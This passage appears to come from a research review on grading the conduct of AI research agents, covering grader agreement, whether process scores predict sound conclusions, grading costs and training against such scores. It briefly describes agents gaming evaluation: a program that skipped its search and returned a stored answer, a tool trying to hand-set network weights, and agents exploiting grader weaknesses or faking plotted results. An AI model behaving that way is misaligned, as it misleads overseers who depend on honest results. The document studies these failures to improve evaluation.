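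The team then ran the checker on 99 submissions. Its results were only weakly related to the official judge's integrity scores. The judge accepted at least one agent's headline numbers, although the checker couldn't trace most of the numbers in that agent's papers. The judge may have missed problems, or the agent may have labeled its files badly.

### Records that can't be read

Any grader that relies on files can miss work that an agent did but didn't record clearly. The checker works best when an agent gives its results descriptive names, so an agent that saved an entropy value as "x2" might get no credit for honest work. A number that isn't in the files may be invented, or the agent may have calculated it and not saved it, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues avoid calling such numbers fabricated.

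Poor records can also make an agent look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues found contradictions by comparing papers with saved results, which is impossible when an agent saves nothing. Counting only proven faults rewards such an agent, but counting every unsupported number as a fault punishes it, perhaps unfairly. Lee and colleagues avoid this choice by making complete records a separate requirement, but 128 of their 135 submissions had inadequate files or records, so they did most of their grading on incomplete evidence.

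An agent can also leave a complete record that is easy to misread. In one of Fei and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to search for the arrangement of a quantum error-correcting code that gave the fewest errors. Its program contained a real search but, as a comment in the code explained, skipped it by default and returned an answer the agent had stored earlier. A grader who checked only that the search existed would have passed the program, so graders had to work out which part of it actually ran.

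### Reading the five elements

None of these studies reports agreement separately for seeds, ablations, controls, baseline fairness and hypothesis revision, so the evidence on each is indirect.

Counting seeds should be the easiest task for graders, because a log that records every run leaves little to interpret. Deciding whether there were enough seeds is harder. Zhang and colleagues called 49.6% of their papers underpowered. They applied that label to papers that used a single seed for a comparison affected by chance, but also to those that used one small dataset or one model size. Reasonable graders could disagree about which papers are underpowered.

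Graders can identify problems with controls and baseline fairness when the problems are in the code, as in the forecasting example. Omissions are harder to assess. A grader can see that an agent ran no ablation, but has to know the field to say which ablation it needed or which stronger baseline it should have included. This may be why the judge had reservations about 30% of the faults it raised in this area.

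The evidence that graders can read conduct accurately is weakest for hypothesis revision. The expert check of Ríos-García and colleagues' reasoning graphs was inconclusive, and Shi and colleagues' revision score was unstable when the same model reread a log. Fei and colleagues also point out that if an agent never considers a second hypothesis, the record contains nothing to compare with the first. A grader then has to think of an alternative, and two graders may think of different ones.

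In the invented optimizer run, two careful graders would almost certainly agree that the agent used one seed per optimizer and tried five learning rates for the new optimizer but only one setting for the old. They would probably agree that the baseline was unfair. But one might give a point for the dated prediction, as on the score sheet, while the other might give none because the agent called its result a confirmation when the evidence was too weak for that.

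## Whether process scores predict sound conclusions

Two graders can agree on every row of the score sheet for the invented optimizer run without knowing whether the new optimizer works. A process score helps people decide what to believe only if well-conducted runs produce true claims more often than badly conducted ones.

We have some reason to expect process scores to predict sound conclusions, since 89% of the announcements by the earlier agent with eight seeds were right, compared with 62% for the agent with one. But real process scores depend on many things besides seeds, such as tidy documentation and efficient searching, and graders make mistakes. We need data to know whether the scores predict sound conclusions.

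### Three things a score might predict

- Task success means a good result on a measure the evaluator already has. For the optimizer run, that is a low validation loss.
- Added information means that the score improves a prediction even when the evaluator already knows how the run ended and what it cost.
- Replication means that the conclusion holds when somebody tests it again. For the optimizer run, the new optimizer would have to win a fair comparison.

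A process score can predict task success without giving the evaluator new information or predicting whether the conclusion is sound. For example, a score that rewards code that runs will predict success, because a crashed program produces no result. But the evaluator can see the crash without the score, and code that runs can still support a false conclusion.

Most of the evidence concerns task success, and most of it comes from fields other than machine learning research.

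### Four studies of task success

The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1. A value of 0 means the two scores have no straight-line relationship.

#### Image analysis

*BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 16 tasks in biological image analysis, such as counting cells or tracking bacteria through 800 frames of video. Each task comes from a published study, so the benchmark can check the agent's files against a known answer and give an outcome score from 0 to 1. For the process score, Claude Sonnet 5 marks each item of an expert-written rubric as pass, fail or unknown. The items cover the choice of method, quality control, figures and documentation. The process score is the share of items passed, weighted by seriousness and excluding unknowns.

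Across 282 runs by six agents, the correlation between the two scores was 0.29, but it fell to 0.09 without the runs that failed almost completely.

A cell biologist also marked 20 of the runs without seeing the judge's marks. The expert's process scores had a correlation of −0.03 with the outcome, and five runs with outcomes below 0.1 still got between 0.74 and 0.82 for process. With only 20 runs, though, the uncertainty is large. The standard method converts r to a scale on which its error follows a bell curve:

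artanh(−0.03) ± 1.96 ÷ √(20 − 3) = −0.03 ± 0.475

Converting back gives a 95% interval from about −0.47 to 0.42. That includes both 0.29 and 0, so the expert's scores may be as predictive as the judge's, or not predictive at all.

The correlation is probably weak partly because agents rarely made the worst mistakes on the rubric. In the expert's marking, runs failed 4% of the critical items, 31% of the major ones and 44% of the minor ones, so much of the variation in scores probably came from less important faults. The judge also gave almost no run a score below 0.5, and a correlation tends to shrink when one of the scores barely varies.

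Noise in the grading also weakens the correlation between process score and outcome. The judge's and the expert's process scores for the same runs had a correlation of only 0.54. If that figure is a fair measure of the score's reliability, removing the noise would raise the correlation with the outcome from 0.29 to about 0.39 (0.29 ÷ √0.54).

A correlation of 0.29 can also be more useful than it sounds. The eight-seed agents are right 27 percentage points more often than the one-seed agents, but if both made the same number of announcements, the correlation between using eight seeds and being right would be only about 0.31. A correlation of 0.09 would correspond to a difference of about 8 percentage points.

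#### General assistant tasks

*ClawTrack* has 320 tasks for general assistants, such as reconciling accounts or planning a trip. Claude Opus 4.8 rates each turn from 0 to 1 for pursuing the right goal (g), efficiency (e), use of information (i) and checking of results (v). The score for the turn is

g × (0.4e + 0.4i + 0.2v),

and the process score is the average over all turns. In more than 16,000 runs by 21 models, its correlation with the task score was 0.47. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a randomly chosen successful run will have a higher process score than a randomly chosen failed one about 75% of the time.

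This relationship exists partly because a language model writes most of the process rubrics with access to the reference solution. In a task about matching sales records, an agent earns top marks for pursuing the goal only if it joins three files on the right columns and sorts the records into all five categories, which nearly solves the task.

The score also penalizes wasted effort that doesn't affect the answer. Opening one irrelevant page lowered a successful run's process score from about 0.78 to 0.66.

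#### Coding

In *RigorBench*, Madiraju and Madiraju (2026) compared four harnesses for coding agents on 100 tasks, using the model Gemini 3.5 Flash throughout. Their process score is a weighted sum of seven measures, including planning, testing and recovery from errors. They built one of the harnesses, Agent-Rigor, which makes the agent plan before it writes code.

Agent-Rigor scored 0.53 for process and 0.83 for outcome, compared with 0.40 and 0.64 for a basic harness. Across the four harnesses, the correlation between average process and outcome scores is about 0.88. Among individual runs within each harness, the correlation was only 0.12 for Agent-Rigor and 0.05 for the basic harness. With about 100 runs in each, the true values could be as high as 0.31 and 0.24, so a modest relationship is still possible.

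The strong correlation between process scores and outcomes across harnesses depends almost entirely on Agent-Rigor. Of the other three harnesses, the one with the lowest process score had the best outcome. About two-thirds of Agent-Rigor's process-score lead over the basic harness comes from the planning measure, which rewards exactly what Agent-Rigor forces agents to do. Madiraju and Madiraju acknowledge this problem.

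#### Literature research

*MiroEval* (2026), from the company MiroMind, compares 13 systems that search the web and write reports. The outcome score combines the report's quality with its factual accuracy. GPT-5.2 grades the process for qualities such as breadth of search, depth of analysis and critical thinking. Across the systems, the correlation between process and outcome scores was 0.88, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.64 to 0.96.

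Half of the process score measures how well the research steps match the final report, so both scores partly depend on the same document. If we count only the other half, the published averages for the 70 text-only tasks give a correlation of about 0.78. That is still high, but it compares whole systems, so it can't show whether a system's better-conducted searches produced its better reports.

### Why a score can rank systems but not runs

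The table compares the correlations. The figures for averages in the first three fields are calculated from each study's published averages.

| Field | What the correlation compares | r |
|---|---|---|
| Image analysis | 282 runs by six agents | 0.29 |
| Image analysis | Runs by one combination of agent and model, without near-zero outcomes | −0.23 to 0.58 |
| Image analysis | Averages of 13 combinations | 0.69 |
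| General assistant tasks | Runs by 21 models | 0.47 |
| General assistant tasks | Averages of 20 models | 0.93 |
| Coding | Runs in one harness | 0.05 and 0.12 |
| Coding | Averages of four harnesses | 0.88 |
| Literature research | Averages of 13 systems | 0.88 |

The correlations are much higher between averages than between individual runs. In an invented example of how this can happen, three systems each do four runs, two with a lower process score and two with a higher one.

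| System | Outcomes of the runs with lower process scores | Outcomes of the runs with higher process scores | Average process score | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 and 0.6 (process 0.4) | 0.2 and 0.6 (process 0.6) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.4 and 0.8 (process 0.5) | 0.4 and 0.8 (process 0.7) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.6 and 1.0 (process 0.6) | 0.6 and 1.0 (process 0.8) | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The correlation between the systems' average process scores and average outcomes is 1. Within each system it is 0, because runs with higher process scores have the same outcomes as the others. Pooling all 12 runs gives a correlation of 0.40. A pooled figure like *ClawTrack*'s 0.47 could therefore come largely from differences between models.

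A more capable model tends to plan better, write clearer notes and get more right answers, even if the notes don't contribute to the answers. Capability may partly explain the link between measuring noise and scoring well in the nanoGPT runs. Averaging also removes much of the luck in individual runs. The *ClawTrack* averages cover up to 687 runs per model, so even small, consistent differences between models are easy to see.

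Differences in task difficulty can create a similar pattern within one system. A hard task can lower both scores because the agent makes more detours and is more likely to fail. In *ClawTrack*, the best models scored 0.10 to 0.15 lower for efficiency on hard tasks than on easy ones. A positive correlation within one system may therefore show only that some tasks were harder. To test whether a run's process score predicts its outcome, an evaluator has to compare runs by the same system on the same task.

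A process score may therefore help someone choose a system but be of little use in deciding whether to believe one of its results. A laboratory choosing between A and C in the invented table should pick C. But if it already uses B, it has no more reason to trust a run with a process score of 0.7 than one with 0.5.

This is a serious limitation because individual runs vary so much. In Pan and colleagues' main comparison, the outcome changed by more than 0.2 between identical attempts for 40% of agent-task pairs. Running time didn't identify the good attempts either. The longest of three differing attempts was the best in only 20 of 70 cases, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

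Choosing a system by its process score can also go wrong. Agentic-J had the highest process score of the six agents that Pan and colleagues ran on the same model, but it came fifth on outcome.

Conduct can matter even when process scores correlate only weakly with sound conclusions within a system. If an agent always uses one seed, the number of seeds can't explain why some of its runs succeed and others fail, even though using more seeds would improve all of them.

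### What a score adds when the result is known

Yan and colleagues designed their study of agents that write tests for software bugs to measure this added information. It worked as follows:

1. An agent gets a program with an unfixed bug and writes a test that should detect it. It can try the test on the faulty program but never sees the fix.
2. Software runs the submitted test on the faulty program. The evaluator can see whether it crashes, passes or fails. This result and the cost of the run form the baseline.
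3. Software runs the test three more times in secret: twice with the real fix and once with an unrelated change. A good test passes both times with the fix and still fails with the unrelated change.
4. A judge reads the record of the run and rates five aspects of the work from 1 to 5. It doesn't learn the official result of step 2 or any of the secret results.
5. A statistical model predicts which tests are good, once from the baseline alone and once from the baseline plus the judge's average rating. Each prediction is for a software project that the statistical model has not seen.

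Of the 1,255 runs, 722 produced a test that failed on the faulty program, as it should, but only 208 of those tests were good. Most of the others failed for a reason unrelated to the bug. Process scores could therefore still help predict which tests were good after the visible result was known.

The baseline alone ranked a good run above a bad one 82.6% of the time (an AUC of 0.826, where chance is 0.5). The table shows what each judge added. The judges are versions of the open-weight model Qwen3, and their sizes are given in billions of parameters.

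| Judge | AUC of its score alone | Gain over the baseline | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.642 | 0.014 | −0.011 to 0.050 |
| 8 billion | 0.676 | 0.020 | −0.014 to 0.060 |
| 14 billion | 0.665 | 0.023 | −0.006 to 0.065 |
| 14 billion, with reasoning | 0.700 | 0.018 | −0.012 to 0.057 |
| 32 billion | 0.728 | 0.050 | 0.013 to 0.095 |

All five scores predicted good tests to some extent on their own, but only the largest judge's score clearly improved predictions when added to the baseline. Letting the 14-billion-parameter judge reason before scoring made its score more accurate but didn't increase this gain, so the extra accuracy probably came from information already in the baseline. Gemma judges followed the same pattern, with a gain of 0.049 from the 27-billion-parameter model and almost none from two smaller ones.

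The gain was also larger for runs by the weakest agent (0.110) than for runs by the strongest (0.012, which may not be a real gain). The visible result was a less reliable sign of quality in the weakest agent's work, so the judge could add more information. Among the 722 tests that failed on the faulty program, 42.0% of those with above-median process scores were good, compared with 17.2% of the rest.

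The most convincing comparison, though also the smallest, comes from Yan and colleagues. They found 46 pairs of runs by the same agent on the same task with the same visible result, where one run's test was good and the other's was not. The largest judge gave the run with the good test a higher score in 26 pairs, a lower score in 9 and the same score in 11. Neither the agent's ability nor the difficulty of the task can explain this, so we can learn something about an individual run from its process score.

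However, the judge's score may reflect the finished test more than the process behind it. The record included the submitted test, and the most predictive of the five ratings was specificity, with an AUC of 0.753. Recovery, the only rating that didn't overlap with the study's definition of a good test, reached 0.517, barely better than chance. The closest equivalent in research might be reviewing the design of the final experiment, which is easier to grade than how an agent changed its mind.

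These results may not carry over to other work, because two software projects supplied 91% of the good tests. Process scores might predict sound conclusions better or worse in machine learning experiments.

### When the score already contains the result

A grader who knows how a run ended may let that influence the process score. When Yan and colleagues told their largest judge how the submitted test had performed on the faulty program, the AUC of its score rose from 0.728 to 0.831. Someone who saw only the higher figure might overestimate how well the judge assessed conduct, because part of the score reflected the result it had been told.

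Showing the judge the real fix made no clear difference, and neither did hiding everything the agent's tools had returned. The second finding is a little worrying, because a judge that does equally well without the tool output may be relying on the agent's own account of its work.

The same problem can affect human graders. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), experts rank agents' attempts to reproduce a figure from a published paper. They read the transcripts and code alongside the original figure. Having the figure makes sense for judging the whole attempt, but the rankings can't show whether the experts would have recognized the best attempt from its conduct alone.

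A process score's formula can also include the result, as Li and colleagues' Solution Framing does. A fair test compares a process score with an outcome that is not in its formula.

### Testing the conclusion again

For open-ended research, process scores would need to predict whether a conclusion holds up in a new test. Medical researchers have long looked for a similar link between how clinical trials are conducted and their results, with mixed findings. Some studies of AI agents come close to testing the link for process scores.

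Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, examined 30 projects in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. AI agents had carried out 20 of the projects and people had written the other ten. An automated grader checked each project in three ways:

- For coherence, it checked whether the evidence supported the claims, including the size and statistical significance of the effects.
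- For reproducibility, it ran the code and had an agent repeat the work without seeing the report.
- For generalizability, it tested whether the finding also applied to a new model, new data or a related task.

In one project, an agent reported a score of 0.66 for its explanation of how a model predicts acronyms. Repeating the evaluation gave a better score, 0.72, but the difference still revealed a fault in the original evaluation. The grader found that the agent had used only some of the examples.

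This design includes both a grade for conduct and a new test of the finding. But more than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, so at most two passed them all, too few to show whether coherent projects replicate more often. Many of the failures were technical, such as missing packages or incompatible code, so they don't show that a conclusion was wrong.

Rerunning an experiment is also different from retesting its conclusion. A rerun of the hypothetical optimizer experiment would keep the untuned baseline, whereas a retest would have to tune it. Bai and colleagues' generalizability check comes closer to a retest than their reproducibility check does, although a finding that doesn't apply to another model can still be true of the original one.

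*ReplicatorBench* (2026) contains 39 tasks in which agents try to replicate published claims from the social and behavioral sciences. Its 3,128 checkpoints, about 80 per task, grade the agents' replication work, but a test of whether process scores predict sound conclusions would need a grade for the original research.

*Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on financial research, measures how much of an apparent gain from one period of market data remains in a separate test period. This measure retests the agent's finding, but the benchmark counts it as a process measure, so a process score that included it would predict replication partly by definition. An evaluator could instead keep it separate and check whether the agent's other conduct predicts it.

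### A study that could settle the question

A better test would take place in machine learning, where experiments are cheap to repeat. It could work like this:

1. Several agents investigate the same set of open questions several times each. Every run ends with one precise claim, such as "this optimizer lowers the loss by at least 0.005 on this kind of model". Negative claims count too.
2. Graders score the conduct before anyone retests the claims. They don't know which agent did the work or what it concluded.
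3. A separate team, which hasn't seen the scores, retests a random sample of the claims. It uses fresh seeds, tunes both methods equally and writes its own implementation.
4. The researchers compare claims by the same agent on the same question and calculate how often those with high and low scores hold up.
5. They check whether the process score still improves the prediction when they already know the reported result, the cost and simple counts such as the number of seeds.

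Graders can assess seeds, controls, ablations and baseline fairness without seeing the results, using code, settings and a list of runs with the scores removed. But they need the results to judge whether an agent responded sensibly to them, so a separate group of graders would have to grade hypothesis revision.

The study would also need to be fairly large. Suppose 60% of claims with high process scores hold up, compared with 40% of claims with low scores. The researchers would need about 95 claims in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the true rates were 55% and 45%, they would need about 390 in each group.

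The retests could still need only a modest amount of computing. A fair retest of the invented optimizer claim takes 20 training runs if it skips the ablation, so 190 such claims would need 3,800 runs. At ten minutes per run on one GPU, that would take about 630 GPU-hours. Writing 190 new implementations and grading the original runs would add to the work.

The retests will sometimes be wrong too. A failed replication may mean the second team made a mistake, especially if its members are also AI agents. If one retest in ten gave the wrong verdict, the measured rates would be 58% and 42% instead of 60% and 40%. The researchers could estimate the error rate by including some claims with known answers.

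Evaluators should also report the results for each element of conduct separately. Running multiple seeds and using fair baselines may predict which claims hold up while running ablations and recording hypotheses may not, and a single total would hide that difference.

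## What it costs to grade conduct

Retesting the 190 claims in the study proposed above would take about 630 GPU-hours, or roughly $1,900 at $3 per GPU-hour. An expert who spent three hours grading each original run would need 570 hours, or $57,000 at $100 an hour. Both prices are assumptions, but at any realistic prices the experts would cost far more than the GPUs.

Besides the reading, somebody has to write the rubric, and some claims can be checked only by running code. Controls and repeated seeds also use up the agent's budget.

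### Writing the rubric

The amount of rubric-writing work per trajectory depends mostly on how many trajectories share a rubric. Lee and colleagues needed separate rubrics for each of their 15 projects, and each project had only nine submissions. The scientists edited the rubrics partly to make them less vague. One draft required an improvement on a "vast majority" of five test functions. The edited version requires an improvement on at least four of the five, and the new method must match the older ones with at most half the measurements.

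If a scientist spent ten hours on each project's rubric at $100 an hour, each rubric would cost $1,000 and add $111 to the cost of each submission. Pan and colleagues used one list of 105 yes-or-no items for all 16 of their image analysis tasks and selected the parts that applied to each. If that list also cost $1,000, it would add less than $4 to the cost of each of the 282 runs in their main comparison.

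A drawback of sharing a rubric is that some items won't fit. Pan and colleagues' expert skipped 13 of the 105 items in at least half of the runs where they appeared. One was about whether the agent had respected the user's restrictions on tools, and it appeared even when the user had set none.

### Reading the trajectory

The studies measured grading effort in different ways, so the table gives each figure per trajectory, alongside the effort of producing that trajectory.

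| Study | Grader | Grading one trajectory | Producing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Agent judge | 28 minutes on average | 14.4 hours on average |
| Fei and colleagues | Agent judge | Limit of 90 minutes per attempt, or 210 if checks are slow | 92 steps on average |
| Kirgis and colleagues | People | About 50 hours | Up to six days |
| Pan and colleagues | One expert | 64 rubric items on average | 7 to 32 minutes and $0.38 to $4.75, depending on the agent |
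| Li and colleagues | Fixed rules | No model calls | $3.90 to $89.90, depending on the model |

Lee and colleagues' judge took 62.95 hours to grade 135 submissions, about 3% of the 1,942.81 hours the agents spent producing them. If that total covers all four gradings of each submission, one grading took about seven minutes. If it covers only one, all four took nearly two hours per submission, or 13% of the production time.

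An evaluator could reduce the number of gradings by grading each submission twice and continuing only if the two verdicts differ. At the judge's 86.5% agreement rate on integrity, this would take an average of at most about 2.3 gradings per submission instead of four, though a few verdicts might change.

Human reading is much slower. Two members of Kirgis and colleagues' team write on the website AI as Normal Technology that the group spent over a hundred hours analyzing the agents' logs. If all of that time went to the two main runs, they took an average of over 50 hours each, or over $5,000 at the assumed rate. Each agent had spent less than $1,500 on model calls. But the team was trying to find out why the agents had failed, which takes longer than filling in a score sheet.

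Pan and colleagues' expert had the more routine job of answering 1,273 rubric items across 20 runs. At an assumed two minutes per item, grading each run would take about two hours and cost more than $200, over 40 times the price of a run by the most expensive agent.

Minor items, such as whether a figure had a color bar, made up more than a third of the items that both the expert and the judge reached a decision on. They carried only a fifth of the weight in the score, so dropping them would save a lot of time and change the scores less than their number suggests.

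A model judge can also become expensive if it reads everything. A log of four million characters is roughly a million tokens (the word fragments that models process and companies charge for), so reading it once costs $5 at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens. If Fei and colleagues' judge reprocessed the whole log on each of the 90 turns it is allowed, instead of searching it, it would process 90 million tokens, which would cost $450 before any discount for repeated text.

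Pan and colleagues limit the cost by choosing the evidence in advance. Their judge receives at most 60,000 characters of code, reports and logs, plus a few images and search results, and answers two items per call. This sometimes leaves out evidence the judge needs. The judge couldn't decide 20% of the items, and the expert, who could open any file, decided 63% of those.

A more expensive judge may not be more accurate. Claude Sonnet 5 and the larger Claude Opus 5 agreed with the expert about equally well, with kappas of 0.67 and 0.66. But Opus 5 left fewer items undecided, only 10%, so the cheaper Sonnet 5 leaves more work for people.

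Grading with fixed rules requires no model calls, and calculating the process scores after a run takes almost no computing. Li and colleagues spent about $100,000 on model calls for their full evaluation, which also included experiments on harnesses and on learning from earlier runs. But the rules need a test score for every checkpoint, and GPT-5.5 averaged ten scored rounds per run. Running the tests that often on GPU tasks could cost more than the simple formulas would lead one to expect.

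The relative cost of a judge depends on the agent it grades. A judge that costs $10 per trajectory would add about 11% to the cost of Li and colleagues' average run with Claude Opus 4.7, but would more than triple the cost of a run with LongCat-2.0.

### Checking claims by running code

Fei and colleagues have their judge check the size and units of important numbers in every trajectory. The judge reruns code only if a number looks suspicious, it can't settle the matter by reading, and the calculation takes little compute to repeat.

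The first kind of check takes almost no work and can find serious errors. One agent reported that a protein and a strand of DNA touched over an area of 47 square angstroms, when the expected area was more than 1,000. The agent had probably mixed up its units. In a weather forecasting task, an agent divided by the number of latitudes (121) instead of longitudes (240). This made the forecast error 1.41 times too large, so the reported 37.9 meters should have been about 26.9. The judge could correct the figure with arithmetic, without running the weather model again.

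Reruns are harder to plan for. Some of the judge's sessions ran out of time during a rerun, before the judge had finished writing its analysis, so the team had to extend the time limit.

The rule also excludes many of the claims that matter most in machine learning. For example, checking whether the gap in the invented optimizer run is real means training more models. Eight seeds for each optimizer is 16 runs, which would cost about $8 if each run takes ten minutes on one GPU, and about $9,200 if each takes a day on eight GPUs. A lab could afford the $8 check for every claim, but would have to save the $9,200 check for claims it planned to act on.

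### A budget for 1,000 trajectories

Suppose a lab has 1,000 trajectories from similar tasks and is choosing between expert reading, an agent judge with an expert check of 5%, and fixed rules alone. The example assumes that:

- an expert costs $100 an hour and needs three hours per trajectory;
- the judge's model calls cost $10 per trajectory;
- one rubric serves all the tasks and takes 40 hours to write;
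- the rules take 80 hours to program and test, and cost almost nothing to run.

| Option | Setup | Grading | Expert check | Total | Per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts read everything | $4,000 | $300,000 | None | $304,000 | $304 |
| Agent judge, 5% check | $4,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 | $29,000 | $29 |
| Fixed rules alone | $8,000 | Near zero | None | $8,000 | $8 |

The expert's check costs more than the judge, even though it covers only 50 trajectories. If the expert and the judge reach the same verdict on 40 of them, the estimated agreement is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. That margin is small enough to identify a bad judge but too large to distinguish a fairly good one from a very good one. It depends on how many trajectories the expert checks, not on their share of the total, so a lab with 10,000 trajectories could also check 50, while a lab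 with 100 would learn very little from checking five.

Developing the rubric can take more expert time than the final check. If Fei and colleagues' three experts each labeled all 50 of their trajectories in all five rounds, they labeled trajectories 750 times, almost as many as if one person had labeled all 800 in the study once.

The budget also leaves out the cost of checking the projects that the judge flags. At the error rates in Luo and colleagues' test, a judge would flag about 348 of 1,000 projects if 100 were faulty. Having an expert read all 348 would cost $104,400, more than three times the total for the agent judge. Halving the false alarms would save $40,500, while doubling the price of the judge would add only $10,000. So a lab that plans to investigate every flagged project has reason to pay for a better judge.

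Fixed rules cost so little that a lab could run them on everything and use the judge only for questions that the rules can't answer.

### What good conduct costs the agent

The 28 extra runs for the invented optimizer claim would usually leave an agent on a fixed budget with fewer runs for trying other ideas.

Suppose an agent can afford 160 training runs. One idea in ten lowers the loss by 0.010 and the rest do nothing. Runs have a standard deviation of 0.008, as before, and earlier work has already measured the baseline precisely. The agent could use its budget in three ways:

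- It tries 160 ideas once each and accepts any that beat the baseline by at least 0.010.
- It tries 20 ideas with eight seeds each and accepts any with an average improvement of at least 0.005.
- It tries 80 ideas once each, then retests the best ten with eight fresh seeds and applies the same 0.005 threshold.

| Plan | Ideas tried | Real improvements accepted | False improvements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
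| One seed each | 160 | 8.0 | 15.2 |
| Eight seeds each | 20 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| One seed, then eight for the best ten | 80 | 3.5 | 0.2 |

These are expected numbers. The third plan finds nearly twice as many real improvements as the second and accepts fewer false ones. It still misses more than half of the good ideas tested, mostly because a single unlucky run in the first stage eliminates them.

A rubric that requires eight seeds for every comparison would push agents toward the second plan. A better rubric would require repetition only for results the agent reports as findings or builds on, and would let it explore with single runs as long as it labels them as such. Jain and Linares's checks on spacecraft programs already work this way.

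Eight seeds isn't always the right number either. To make a gap equal to 2.5 standard errors, as in the optimizer example, each side needs

2 × (2.5 × standard deviation ÷ gap)² seeds.

With a standard deviation of 0.008, detecting a gap of 0.020 takes two seeds per side, a gap of 0.010 takes eight, and a gap of 0.005 takes 32. The standard deviation has to come from earlier runs, because two seeds are too few to estimate it. The agent should also decide in advance what size of gap matters, because if it used the gap from a lucky first result, the formula would give too few seeds.

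In one of Lee and colleagues' projects, agents had to test a new way of describing atoms by fitting models to 5%, 10% and so on up to 95% of the training data, with ten random selections at each level. This takes 190 fits for one method on one material. Comparing two methods takes 760 fits on the minimum of two materials and 1,520 on all four. The scientist who edited the task had to know which measurements mattered to choose what to drop. They kept the ten selections but removed two other measurements from the success conditions, including one of computing speed.

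Repeating experiments doesn't always take resources away from new ideas, because agents often leave resources unused. Kirgis and colleagues' two agents left money and several hours unused, although they could monitor their spending and were told to use up the budget. More time alone may not improve conduct. Lee and colleagues compared each agent's runs across projects and found almost no link between how long a run took and how many integrity items it passed. Harder projects may take longer, which could hide a benefit of extra time, but a developer who wants more controls and seeds probably has to ask for them specifically.

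## Whether process scores survive being trained against

A developer can instruct an agent to include controls and seeds, or train it to do so. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the agent's attempts at a task, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. Training on a score for conduct should teach the agent to run better experiments, but it also reinforces anything the grader mistakes for good conduct. A grader that judges most ordinary runs correctly may be much less accurate with an agent that has had thousands of chances to find its weaknesses.

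### Rewarding steps in mathematics

In an early comparison of the two kinds of reward, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a language model in several ways on grade-school word problems. They measured how often its final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step.

To grade the steps, people read a problem, a correct solution and the model's solution, then marked the first major mistake. All the steps before it counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. These labels were used to train a step grader, a second model that predicts whether a solution is right so far. An answer grader learned only from whether each solution ended in the right answer.

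| What the model learned from | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reward from the answer grader | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then reward from the answer grader | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then reward from the step grader | 12.9% | 3.8% |

When training rewarded only right answers, about one in eight solutions with correct answers contained a wrong step. The answer grader reduced this share about as much as the step grader did, although it was trained without labels for wrong steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels better than they matched the final answers. In short arithmetic problems, spotting a wrong step is probably the easiest way to predict a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not hold for other datasets. The answer grader also offers little help with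 open-ended research, which has no answers to train it on.

Experimental choices are harder to grade than steps in a word problem. A reader can check a line of arithmetic against the lines above it, but to judge whether an untuned baseline is acceptable, someone has to tune it and see how much it improves. Uesato and colleagues counted a step as a major mistake if it was false or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. That definition is hard to apply to an agent that skips a control, because the agent has nothing to undo and may still run the control later.

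Even in arithmetic, the people checking the solutions often disagreed. The 3.8% in the table is an average. It would be 7.1% if one person's objection were enough to count a solution as faulty, and 0.5% if two people had to object. Graders of research will probably disagree more, which gives an agent more grading mistakes to exploit.

### Training an agent to replicate papers

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, from the company Inherent, applies this kind of training to whole experiments. The team removed one results figure from a published paper and asked an agent to recreate it by running the experiment. The agent had one hour on a seventh of a GPU, so it often had to design a smaller experiment that still tested the paper's claim. The task set, Replica, has 310 tasks from 100 papers. The 242 training tasks come from machine learning papers, and the 68 test tasks from papers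 that apply AI to other sciences.

The agent they trained, Faraday, is a model with 27 billion parameters that uses a much larger one, GPT-5.5, as a tool for writing code. Its reward is the average of five scores, each from 0 to 1:

- how closely the new figure resembles the original;
- how well the results support the paper's claim;
- whether the experiment implements and tests what the paper describes;
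- how well the agent used its computing budget;
- whether it acted with integrity, which means following its instructions and not cheating.

Claude Opus 4.7 writes each task's rubric without seeing the original figure, so that the criteria focus on the claim instead of details such as axis range. The team hides the rubric from Faraday during training because an agent that could read it might satisfy the listed items and neglect everything else.

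The judge, GPT-5.5, gets the original figure and the agent's code, files and full record, and has ten minutes to explore them. It can rerun code, which helps it catch an agent that drew the expected curve without running the experiment. The team averages three gradings of each attempt. The judge divides the credit among the agent's turns, so training has the most effect on the turns that mattered most.

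Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine learning tasks and 60% of the test tasks. Its average score on the test tasks was 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's. Its advantage over Claude came from the figure, the claim and the depth of the experiments. It only matched Claude on integrity and faithful implementation, the two parts of the score closest to honest conduct. Matching Claude there could still be a big improvement for Faraday, whose overall score before training was the lowest of all the agents tested.

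Some of the runs do show better conduct. In one task about how the amount of training data affects a model, Faraday repeated each experiment five times and reported the spread, while the best GPT-5.5 run used one seed. In another task, Faraday's coding tool tried to set a network's weights by hand after training failed. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. But the team picked these examples from the tasks where Faraday had its biggest leads, so they don't show how it usually behaves.

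The reward also lets high scores elsewhere offset dishonesty. A run that scores 0 on integrity could still get 0.8 overall if its other four scores were perfect. Treating integrity as a condition for reward would avoid this. A judge that detected the cheating would probably lower some of the other scores too.

### Did Faraday learn science or its judge's taste?

Faraday's training and final scoring used the same judge model and type of rubric, so some of the gain may come from habits that match this judge's biases. The human evidence reduces this concern only slightly.

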